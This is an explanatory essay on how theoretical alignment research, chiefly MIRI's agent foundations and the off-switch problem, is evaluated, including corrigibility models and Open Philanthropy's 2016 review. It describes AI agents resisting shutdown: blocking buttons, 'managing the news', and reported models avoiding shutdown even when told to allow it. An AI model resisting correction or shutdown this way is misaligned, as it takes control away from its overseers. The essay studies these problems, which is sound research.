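# Judging the quality of junior theoretical alignment work without empirical feedback

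## How early alignment theory was done and why it was hard to judge

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, especially systems that might one day be smarter than the people running them. From about 2013 to 2022, much of this research was theoretical. Researchers produced definitions, arguments, theorems and proposals because the systems they worried about did not exist yet and nobody could run experiments on them. Much of this work came from newcomers, including students, programmers and mathematicians with little or no record in the field. When a newcomer posted a proof or a proposal, no benchmark could show whether it was any good. A few senior researchers sometimes read it, and their opinion strongly influenced who else read it, whether its author got funding, and whether the work continued.

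### Agent foundations

The best-known body of such theory is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how idealised agents should reason, decide and trust their own conclusions. Its centre was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, recalled that around 2014 MIRI was "pretty much the whole field".

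MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and getting the agent to cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, on subjects such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI gave the agenda the name "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a new one on machine learning.

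One example comes from Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which asks readers to imagine a computer program that describes a whole universe, with an agent as one of its subroutines. The obvious way to find the agent's best action is to work out what would follow from each possible action. But the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic program, so it will output exactly one action, and the question of what "would happen" if it output a different one has no clear meaning. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to identify the best action even in principle, given full knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power.

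Soares and Fallenstein started with theory rather than working systems because they distrusted tests. They cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to build an oscillator, turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A cleverer search process could find stranger shortcuts, so they argued that good behaviour in testing would not be enough. Confidence in a system would also require an exact account of the problem it should solve and of why it solves it. Theorists could start describing the problem straight away, but explaining why a system solves it had to wait until somebody could build one.

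Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can build the full tree, but practical chess programs are based on the idea. The analogy explains what Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do, but not how anyone would know whether they had done it. Shannon's readers could check the tree against the known rules of chess, and general intelligence had no comparable rules.

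### How newcomers came in

According to Soares, people generally joined MIRI either by attending a workshop and getting to know the staff, or by making progress on the agenda alone and telling MIRI about it. For people working alone, the quickest start was to find an open problem on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for unpolished partial results, then solve it and post a link. Soares warned that the posts could be "quite opaque". By 2019, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had taken over the site's role.

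Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who wrote the agenda, had both come through the workshops. MIRI (2014) announced in March of that year that it had hired Fallenstein, who had attended four, and Soares, who had worked through much of MIRI's course list in time for the one in December 2013, when he was still at Google. *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* recounts that he was offered the job soon afterwards and that a dozen papers followed. He became executive director after a little over a year as a research fellow, so a newcomer could become one of the judges in under two years.

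In May 2014 MIRI (2014) also began to fund workshops organised by outsiders, under the name MIRIx. Even a few friends meeting informally to read papers qualified. MIRI said it was paying for these workshops to get more people thinking about the problems, and to find people to invite to its main workshops or hire. It listed fifteen groups, from Canberra to Zagreb, before the programme ended in 2024. Individuals received small sums too. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records a $150,000 grant for stipends to programmers and other technical people considering a career change.

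MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written with the MIRIx groups in mind, advised them to let their own taste drive them and not to measure themselves by external metrics, which would make progress seem very difficult. The guide also urged each group to name people who could decide on membership "by fiat, without having to justify or explain". MIRI chose its own staff in a similar way. Soares later wrote that until 2018 it required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, the largely unspoken judgement by which a researcher picks problems and rates work. Such advice may well help people learn to think for themselves, but it gives outsiders very little to aim at, and people guessed at what was required. Shimi reported that MIRI's work had led several newcomers, including Shimi, to believe that they needed very advanced mathematics before they could contribute at all.

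### Four questions for a judge

Judging a newcomer's paper means asking whether it is valid, whether it is new, whether it advances the problem it sets out to address, and whether that problem matters for making real AI systems safe. A paper can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and in agent foundations some were harder to judge than others.

Validity was the easiest quality to judge, at least in mathematical work. One early MIRI result concerns programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about each other. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With tools from provability logic, one can compute how any two of these programs will behave, in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the size of the problem. A logician can check this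 result without having an opinion about AI risk. Informal arguments are harder to check because the reader first has to work out the premises.

Researchers normally check whether an idea is new by searching the literature, but much of the literature on early alignment theory was blog posts. Updateless decision theory, one of the field's main ideas, began in posts by Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and others. From 2018, no search could find everything, because MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its new results internal. One drawback Soares listed was that the policy made it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.

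Judging whether a paper advances a problem requires a statement of that problem, and the agenda's problems were often requests for one. One example is "naturalized induction". An older theory by Ray Solomonoff describes ideal prediction by an observer who stands outside the world and receives data from it. Soares and Fallenstein asked for the equivalent when the observer is part of the world. They wanted to know how to state the induction problem formally, which possible worlds count, and how to score the agent. A contributor can answer with a definition, and a reader can confirm that it is consistent without knowing whether it is the right one. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi warned against judging a formal definition by the standards of mathematics while neglecting the purpose it was meant to serve.

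Relevance was the hardest quality to judge. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying under Shimi's post, explained that nobody expected a safe AI design to look like decision theory. The reasoning was that people confused about something so basic probably can't find a safe design efficiently, much as people unsure whether a machine can compute chess moves at all can't design a good chess program. That argument is respectable, but it puts the benefit several steps away from the theorem, so readers can't judge the benefit by inspecting the theorem. Shimi gave the doubters' case that the required formalisation may be impossible, that there may be no time to finish it, and that if advanced AI grows out of neural networks, the task is to align those. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had to take a position on the same question when it reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016.

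Established sciences also rely on expert opinion to decide what is important. *On the evaluation of scientific work*, an essay from the Weizmann Institute of Science, argues that evaluating a piece of work takes more than understanding its technical content, and depends mainly on the overview that experts have of their field. But an established field has many experts at many institutions. When one organisation makes up nearly the whole field, most of the people with an overview work there or learned the subject from those who do.

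### Deconfusion

MIRI called the goal of its theoretical work "deconfusion". In the organisation's 2018 strategy update, Soares defined this as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gave infinity as an example. A ten-year-old who has heard that 8 plus infinity is still infinity can subtract infinity from both sides, conclude that 8 = 0, and have no idea what went wrong. Soares wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts that an ordinary student can now learn without being as good a mathematician as Cantor. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the same update that MIRI's efforts would look "mostly inane" without the idea of deconfusion.

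Deconfusion is hard to judge because it comes in degrees and has no natural end point. Soares wrote that the exciting thing about logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was that researchers were now a little less in the dark, rather than any particular theorem. Nobody can write the test in advance either, because, as Soares put it, "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and someone who could say exactly what would count as success would already have done much of the work. Soares conceded that for the time being people had to recognise deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations. In a footnote, Soares added that a clarifying insight usually sounds obviously true once somebody states it, which makes it hard to present as a result, and that he knew of no AI venue that would publish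 one as such.

Even work held up as a success can be questioned later. Bensinger offered Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality as a case of real deconfusion. Shimi answered that a later MIRI project, Finite Factored Sets, had argued that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted. The essay *confusion isn't going away* argues more generally that people become less confused about any particular question, but their interests grow along with their understanding, so their total confusion need not shrink.

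Soares preferred a more hopeful precedent. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later compressed them into a few equations. On this view, a field's early papers should read like Faraday's notebooks. But Faraday's intuitions came from experiments, and Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz later produced. Their contemporaries could therefore judge the work by experimental results as well as by whether it seemed to make things clearer.

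### What a judge can use in place of experiment

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in April 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks which parts of alignment research people could hand over to AI systems. Carlsmith thinks the answer depends heavily on which parts people can evaluate, and divides research into three kinds on that basis. "Number-go-up" work has a crisp metric, such as a language model's error in predicting text, and the evaluator checks whether it improved. "Normal science" has fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but empirical tests and formal methods are strong tools for answering them. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category. In "conceptual research" neither tool helps much, so the evaluator has to rely on thinking and arguing. Philosophy and futurism are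 the standard examples, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of reaching agreement in them.

The distinction between normal science and conceptual research depends on how people evaluate a piece of work, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. Work in agent foundations can fall into both categories. A MIRI theorem is normal science as a piece of logic but conceptual research as a contribution to alignment, and Carlsmith lists theoretical work on the nature of agency under the latter. Checking the proof is a reliable way to evaluate the logic, but it leaves the harder question of what the theorem contributes to alignment. Carlsmith also observed that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and a 2026 study later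 measured that disagreement among experienced researchers.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that readers can usually confirm that a paper is missing a key idea once somebody names the idea, but they can't confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Rejections therefore come with reasons that others can examine more often than approvals do. The problem has outlasted MIRI's dominance of the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research still contains many tasks without clear evaluation criteria, and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

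Shimi drew a more permissive conclusion from the lack of experiments, which was that alignment researchers should use every way of producing knowledge they can find and say openly which one they are using. Alignment is like having to cure a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists model, predict and test, and engineers try things and fix what breaks, but there are no patients yet for either approach. Shimi argued that results from today's systems are still useful, but that they apply to the real problem only by analogy and so lose the privileged position experimental results have in other fields.

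Theoretical computer science was Shimi's favourite source of argument styles. Researchers in that field often prove that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version is already hard. Shimi applied this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises hard for the measure. For example, if someone who puts on running shoes only to run starts trying to put them on as often as possible, they will not do much running. A common objection is that human values change, so there is no fixed target for the measure to miss. The reply is that a fixed target ought to be easier to hit than a moving one, so if the fixed target is already hard, the moving one is at least as hard. Shimi granted that critics could dispute whether the moving target is really harder, but this gives them a specific claim to examine, where too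 often they had only complained that the style of argument was odd. Identifying that claim doesn't tell anyone which style of argument to trust when two of them conflict.

### Good because it works, or good because people agree

Shimi found that machine-learning venues almost never published conceptual alignment work, so it rarely received the regular judgement that journals and conferences can provide. Even a researcher who thought those venues were opening up to AI safety named logical induction as the kind of paper that was very hard to get published there. People often relied on reputation to judge the work instead.

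Ruby Bloom (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes two ways of judging research. In direct evaluation, people can see that the research helps them reach a goal they care about. No one has aligned a superintelligent system, so calling alignment research good means predicting that it will turn out to help. In Bloom's view, experiments on current models do not remove the need for prediction, since their relevance to aligning a superintelligent system is itself a prediction. People therefore rely on agreement, and the agreement of leading figures counts for more because others rated their work highly, including people who gained their own influence in the same way. Bloom calls this eigen-evaluation, by analogy with PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the ranks of the pages that link to it.

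An example with three imaginary researchers shows what this can do. Ada starts with a standing of 2 because an early post happened to be read. Ben and Cal start with 1 each. All three do equally good work. In each round, everyone has time to read one colleague, chooses the one with the higher standing, and endorses their work. Each endorsement adds the endorser's standing to the author's. In round one, Ben and Cal both read Ada, who rises to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Ben and Cal are tied, so Ada picks Ben because the two once met at a workshop, and Ben rises to 1 + 2 = 3. Nobody reads Cal. After that there are no more ties, and everyone makes the same choice in every round. The last column of the table gives Cal's share if everyone instead reads both colleagues and splits the endorsement equally between them.

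| Round | Ada | Ben | Cal | Cal's share of all standing | Cal's share if everyone reads both colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 3.1% | 33.2% |

Ada's lead over Cal goes from 2 to 1 to 16 to 1 in three rounds, and Ben has nearly half of all the standing because a tie was broken in his favour. The last column also weights votes by standing, but there the early lead fades, so the damage comes from people using reputation to decide what to read. Bloom thought eigen-evaluation a fine system where direct feedback is missing, perhaps the best available, so long as people contribute their own judgements. It degrades when they mostly defer to others, and Bloom wanted the field to be "more like a prediction market and less like a fashion subculture". Deference hurts newcomers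 most. An unknown inventor with a flying machine can fly it to show that it works, but an unknown theorist has to persuade people, in a field with far more to read than its founders faced.

A commenter objected that Bloom had left out the obvious alternative, which is to examine the reasons for thinking the research will help. The commenter gave the example of a roomful of people multiplying 67 by 23 in their heads. Most will get 1,541, and anyone who disagrees can ask for the working, then either accept it or produce better working that convinces the rest. They reach a consensus without relying on anyone's reputation. Bloom conceded that people might accept even the underlying rules of arithmetic on their own judgement, but doubted that the example scaled to anything interesting, and "def not alignment research". The commenter held that it was the central example of what would work in alignment.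 The commenter agreed that reputation comes to dominate because intermediate results are hard to interpret, but considered this a failure of the field and not a reason to define good research by reputation. Bloom replied that maybe it was a reason.

The commenter is plainly right about validity, and much of agent foundations was mathematics that a patient outsider could check. Relevance is harder to settle this way. Two careful people can follow every step of an argument and still disagree over a premise about what future AI systems will be like, and no calculation can resolve the disagreement. In such cases, the commenter wanted an argument to survive several rounds of cross-examination that bring out its hidden assumptions. That takes hours of a capable reader's time, and in the example above nobody gave Cal any of that time.

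## Progress and restatement in the off-switch problem

The off-switch problem is small, and researchers have debated it since 2010 in enough detail to show how such cross-examination works. They want to design an AI agent that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it, and that otherwise does its job well. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on, so a capable agent has a reason to disable the off switch or talk its operators out of using it. If the designers make shutdown attractive, the agent has a reason to press the switch itself. Researchers have not yet agreed on a solution.

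### Yudkowsky's account of progress

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, used the off switch to explain what progress in the field looked like. He did so in an email written before Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's papers, and Soares (2016) published part of it in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Yudkowsky wrote that people begin by joking that they want AIs to have an off switch but that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. They make progress when they realise that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to its switch. The next step is a solution in "unbounded form", for an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. A version that works with the machine-learning techniques of the time comes much later.

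By this account, a failed proposal can be progress. Yudkowsky wrote that Stuart Armstrong's original idea for the off switch "completely failed to work" but was still far ahead of the joke. A student who has seen the idea fail knows that there is a problem to solve. Yudkowsky expected much of the benefit to come from getting more people to recognize this, which did not take complex mathematics.

Like Soares, he expected good ideas to sound obvious once stated. He thought a technique that people could use in a safe AI would probably have a core about three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a hard-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". He may well be right about good ideas, but empty restatements look obvious too, so MIRI can learn very little about an idea's quality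 from reviewers finding it obvious.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person with a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, the score it gives to each possible outcome, so that it values the explosion exactly as much as no explosion and has no reason to seize the detonator. For worlds where the explosion happens, the designers subtract the average score of those worlds and add the average score of worlds with the same history but no explosion. They can do this without understanding the AI's goals.

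Armstrong proved that the altered agent is indifferent, but was less sure that it would stay that way. He wrote that it "feels evident" that a self-improving AI would keep the correction, but added in the next sentence that this was "not automatically true".

Armstrong then joined three MIRI researchers to examine the idea in a simple model. Their paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In the model, the agent takes an action *a*, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The paper sets five requirements. The agent should shut down after a press, should not prevent a press, and should not cause one. Any subsystem or successor it builds should also obey the button. Subject to these four requirements, the agent should pursue its normal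 goal.

The model has two utility functions, U_N for the normal goal and U_S for shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues combined them as follows:

- Without a press: U = U_N
- After a press: U = U_S + f(a)
- The correction: f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E stands for the value the agent expects, given its action. The correction adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected total is therefore the same whether or not the switch is pressed, whatever action it takes.

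Suppose the task is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed. Without a correction, an agent that leaves the button alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Blocking the button lowers the task's value to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, so the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 and blocks it. With a correction of 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not it is pressed, and blocking it is worth only 9, so the agent no longer has a motive to interfere.

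Now suppose the button is also meant to stop some heavy machinery that the agent controls, but the cable to the machinery has snapped. The agent would lose 1 unit of the task by repairing it. If the programmers press the button and the machinery keeps running, U_S is −100.

| Action | Task value without a press | Shutdown value after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
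| Leave a working button alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave the cable broken | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |
| Repair the cable | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The agent leaves the cable broken because the correction grows to 110, which fully compensates it for the failed shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent of this design will not accept any loss on its task to keep its shutdown behaviour working, no matter how low the consequences score under U_S.

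Soares and colleagues also found a stranger failure, which they called "managing the news". Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press too. The agent therefore builds the arm, arranging its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

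They thought a different kind of reasoning might fix it, in which the agent asks what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. The maintenance failure looked harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself, which is central to the method. They also acknowledged that two of their own requirements conflict, since an agent can't behave exactly like a normal maximiser before a press and also use resources to stay easy to shut down. They concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

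### A contest on an open problem

In late 2022 the organisers of a new contest took the paper as their starting point. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited 500-word proposals on the shutdown problem and on a second problem, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The "main target audience" was people who had never done alignment research. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest. Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, was one of the four named judges.

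An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem or otherwise advanced the science, a quarter for understanding such a problem, and a quarter for stating the proposal's limitations. None of the marks depended on showing that the proposal worked. When critics objected that the criteria were subjective, the organisers replied that they would have preferred precise ones, but nobody had yet defined these problems well enough. One commenter counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference between the four judges. The organisers answered that the judges were among the few people who had thought hard about the two problems.

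Even specialists disagreed about whether the problem was still open, and a newcomer reading the comments on the announcement could have concluded that it was solved, open or hopeless. Koen Holtman, who had published on the problem, commented that he considered the technical side "mostly solved". He listed papers with mathematical proofs, some of them his own, and blamed the 2015 paper for the "myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He thought the paper had used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual, though the paper itself had suggested a similar fix for managing the news. One reader answered that some of Holtman's solutions avoided the core difficulty, since a powerful AI has to search for ways to reach its goals. Another, partway through one of his papers, thought that solving MIRI's toy version would be "a big deal" but that Holtman's claim was misleading about real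 systems. This reader also believed that MIRI had proved the problem impossible. Holtman replied that MIRI had only proved that one approach failed.

*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, posted in July 2023, reports 118 submissions to the two contests and seven final prizes. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility result built on two conditions that sound harmless. Snyder's "sane pure bets" condition requires an agent to prefer the action with the higher expected value when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown. Snyder's "weak indifference" condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it does better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't. An agent that always satisfies both conditions must have cyclic preferences, as an example with four actions and made-up numbers shows.

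| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value with shutdown | Value without shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Sane pure bets puts A above B and C above D. Weak indifference puts B above C, since 11 beats 10 and 1 beats 0, and it puts D above A for the same reason. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Utility indifference avoids this cycle by violating sane pure bets. It ranks options only by their value without shutdown, so it favors D over C, although both carry the same chance of shutdown and C has a far higher expected value. The same fault led the other agent to build an arm for the coin toss. Soares, as judge, expected the result to be a useful tool because people could ask which condition any new proposal violates and why.

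### Thornley's theorems

The largest prize, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose entry contained two theorems and a proposed solution. Soares praised it for splitting the problem into finer assumptions and called it "a great start", but wanted it shorter and deeper. Thornley developed the theorems into a journal article with three, *The shutdown problem* (2024). The 2015 results covered agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley asked how far the assumptions could be weakened before the problem disappeared.

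The First Theorem has six conditions. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and must not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so. An agent that meets all six will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed.

Taken alone, that is close to a truism. It matters because the Second Theorem shows that useful agents will usually have such a preference. The theorem assumes Completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is exactly indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer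 a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, the agent has a preference about when it is shut down. The Third Theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss now in order to control the button later, and that a more patient agent will accept a bigger loss.

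An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can use the conditions as a checklist, asking of each whether they could train a useful agent to break it and whether that would help. At first glance, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes, but thought Completeness was the most promising. An agent that breaks Completeness has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains when one is slightly improved. Someone has such a gap if they can't choose between two careers and still can't after one employer adds $100 to the salary. An agent could prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length but have no preference between any short run and any long one.

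### Testing the proposal

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* by training simple agents to move around a grid collecting coins. Each agent ran through the same grid many times, and its reward for a given length of run shrank each time it chose that length again. The agents learned the best strategy, which was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible for each length.

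In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the paper's October update, they reported that the order in which the prompts listed the options had produced part of the earlier result, and that they had therefore rerun the experiments on four models with the order shuffled. On a scale where 1 means an even split between short and long runs, the retrained models scored from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training.

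A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score to influence their own shutdown. In one prompt, a model is writing a legal brief. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The model can raise the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but the brief will then score two points less in either case. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser accepts it, and a model with no preference about when it stops should refuse. The new training lowered the share of answers that accepted the trade by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The effect is modest, and choosing from a written list is very different from controlling a real switch. But a flaw in the experiment was discovered within six months, and the team could measure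 how much it affected the results, which nobody could have done for a purely conceptual claim.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but disputes its implications. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to having defied one. Such an AI would not meet the theorem's condition about tampering. Thorstad argues that getting from the theorem to a catastrophe also requires assuming that the AI is badly confused about human wishes or hardly cares about them.

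Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that anyone could be confident such a dislike was general and strong enough. The two disagree about how much good behaviour a designer may assume in an AI that people need to switch off. The theorems can't settle that, and experiments haven't. Thorstad describes one in which researchers warned thirteen models that their next maths problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable avoided it between 88% and 95% of the time. When plainly instructed to allow the shutdown, one avoided it 0% of the time and another 2%, but the third still avoided it 72% of the time.

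Thorstad also objects that Thornley's training makes an agent less useful. If pressing a button extends the run, an agent trained this way will still press it only half the time, however many more coins the extra time would let it collect. Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected score would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but they use a different measure because an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

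Thornley wants the agent to have a property called Neutrality, which means roughly that it never gives up part of its task to shift the odds between shorter and longer runs. Repairing the cable in the earlier example is such a sacrifice, because it makes an early stop more likely and loses 1 unit of the task in either case. An agent with only Neutrality would leave the cable broken, as the 2015 agent did. Thornley's contest entry proposed training the agent separately to maintain its button, and the plan still depends on that training working.

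### Progress or new words

A new formulation is progress if it lets someone do something they couldn't do before, such as rule out a design or prove a consequence. Armstrong's 2010 proposal meets this standard because it was precise enough for someone to show that it fails. The 2015 paper meets it more clearly, since it traced the failure to the correction term and set two tests for later proposals. Thornley discussed both by name in his entry and acknowledged that it might be hard to train an agent not to manage the news. Snyder's result is more limited progress, because it rules out all designs that keep both of Snyder's conditions, but only those.

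Other steps were mostly relabelling. Thornley and colleagues called their idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal in 2024 and the POST-Agents Proposal in 2025, but the abstract still described the same reward, measures and experiment. Lists of requirements are harder to classify. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, asks for an AI that wants to preserve its off switch and doesn't want to prevent or cause a press. Thornley's list asks the agent to shut down after a press, to leave the button alone and otherwise to be competent. The lists look similar, but Thornley's omits preserving the switch, the requirement the 2015 design failed. Thornley notes the narrower scope in a footnote, but someone who read only the newer list could easily miss it.

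*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) deliberately drops the requirement that an agent must not seek its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson argue that an AI that wants to be shut down will switch itself off if it escapes control, before it harms anyone. Soares and colleagues (2015) had objected that such an agent might cause harm deliberately to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this problem is less serious than it looks. Their proposal is a real change because it accepts designs that the 2015 requirements reject. Whether it is an improvement depends on how often an AI could get itself shut down by threatening people.

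Yudkowsky's order of stages has not held up so well. In 2026, researchers were training language models using Thornley's proposal, although there was no agreed solution even for an agent with unlimited computing power. His account would also have been little help to a newcomer with a short, obvious-looking idea, because on his account reviewers will be unimpressed whether the idea is good or empty.

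The 2015 paper was more useful to a newcomer. Anyone comfortable with expected values could rework the cable and coin examples in an afternoon and try a new idea on them, without knowing anyone at MIRI. A newcomer in 2022 who planned to add a penalty for tampering would have read on the second page that the agent would search for a kind of tampering the penalty did not cover. The paper was much less help in judging whether any of this would make a real AI safer. It described the eventual solution as "quite likely" to look nothing like its framework.

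## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers

A funder has to judge whether research is relevant before deciding how much to pay for it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff had been talking to MIRI for years but still found the research especially difficult to evaluate, so they organised what is probably the most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations to date.

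### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because the grant would pay for more such hires and the funder wanted to know what one more would add. This also reduced a conflict of interest, since Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have collaborated on older papers. MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013, and most of its researchers were fairly recent hires, so much of the work under review came from people in their first years in the field.

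Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave two groups of judges different questions in an email that Soares later published. He asked the outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, to assess the arguments, how novel the results were, how hard they were to get, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He asked the four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

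Two advisers read each of the four written-up results. Three of the results also had two outside reviewers each. The fourth, a paper on self-reference, had only one because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone else with the right background. Program officer Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter for safety. Everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

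### The three published papers

Three of the results were finished papers. One of these, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), is about software that checks proofs, including proofs about software like itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one of the advisers illustrated the kind of problem it addresses with an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, the system could require a proof that the new version is safe. But the new version will also rely on proofs when it installs its own successors, so the old version has to rely on proofs it hasn't yet checked. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic of the strength needed here can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't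 simply certify its own standard of proof.

Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of levels, each with a slightly different standard. A program that starts with three levels can approve a successor with two, which can approve a successor with one. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of certain very large sets. Their software automatically proves the theorems that link one level to the next. It does this in HOL, a formal logic that proof-checking programs use.

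The other two papers deal with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements whose truth is logically determined but that nobody has time to work out. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) approaches the problem through logic. A reviewer gave the example of the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. Standard probability theory assigns this claim a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is mathematically determined. Someone who can't compute the digit would like to assign about 1/10, and have the probabilities for all ten digits add up to 1.

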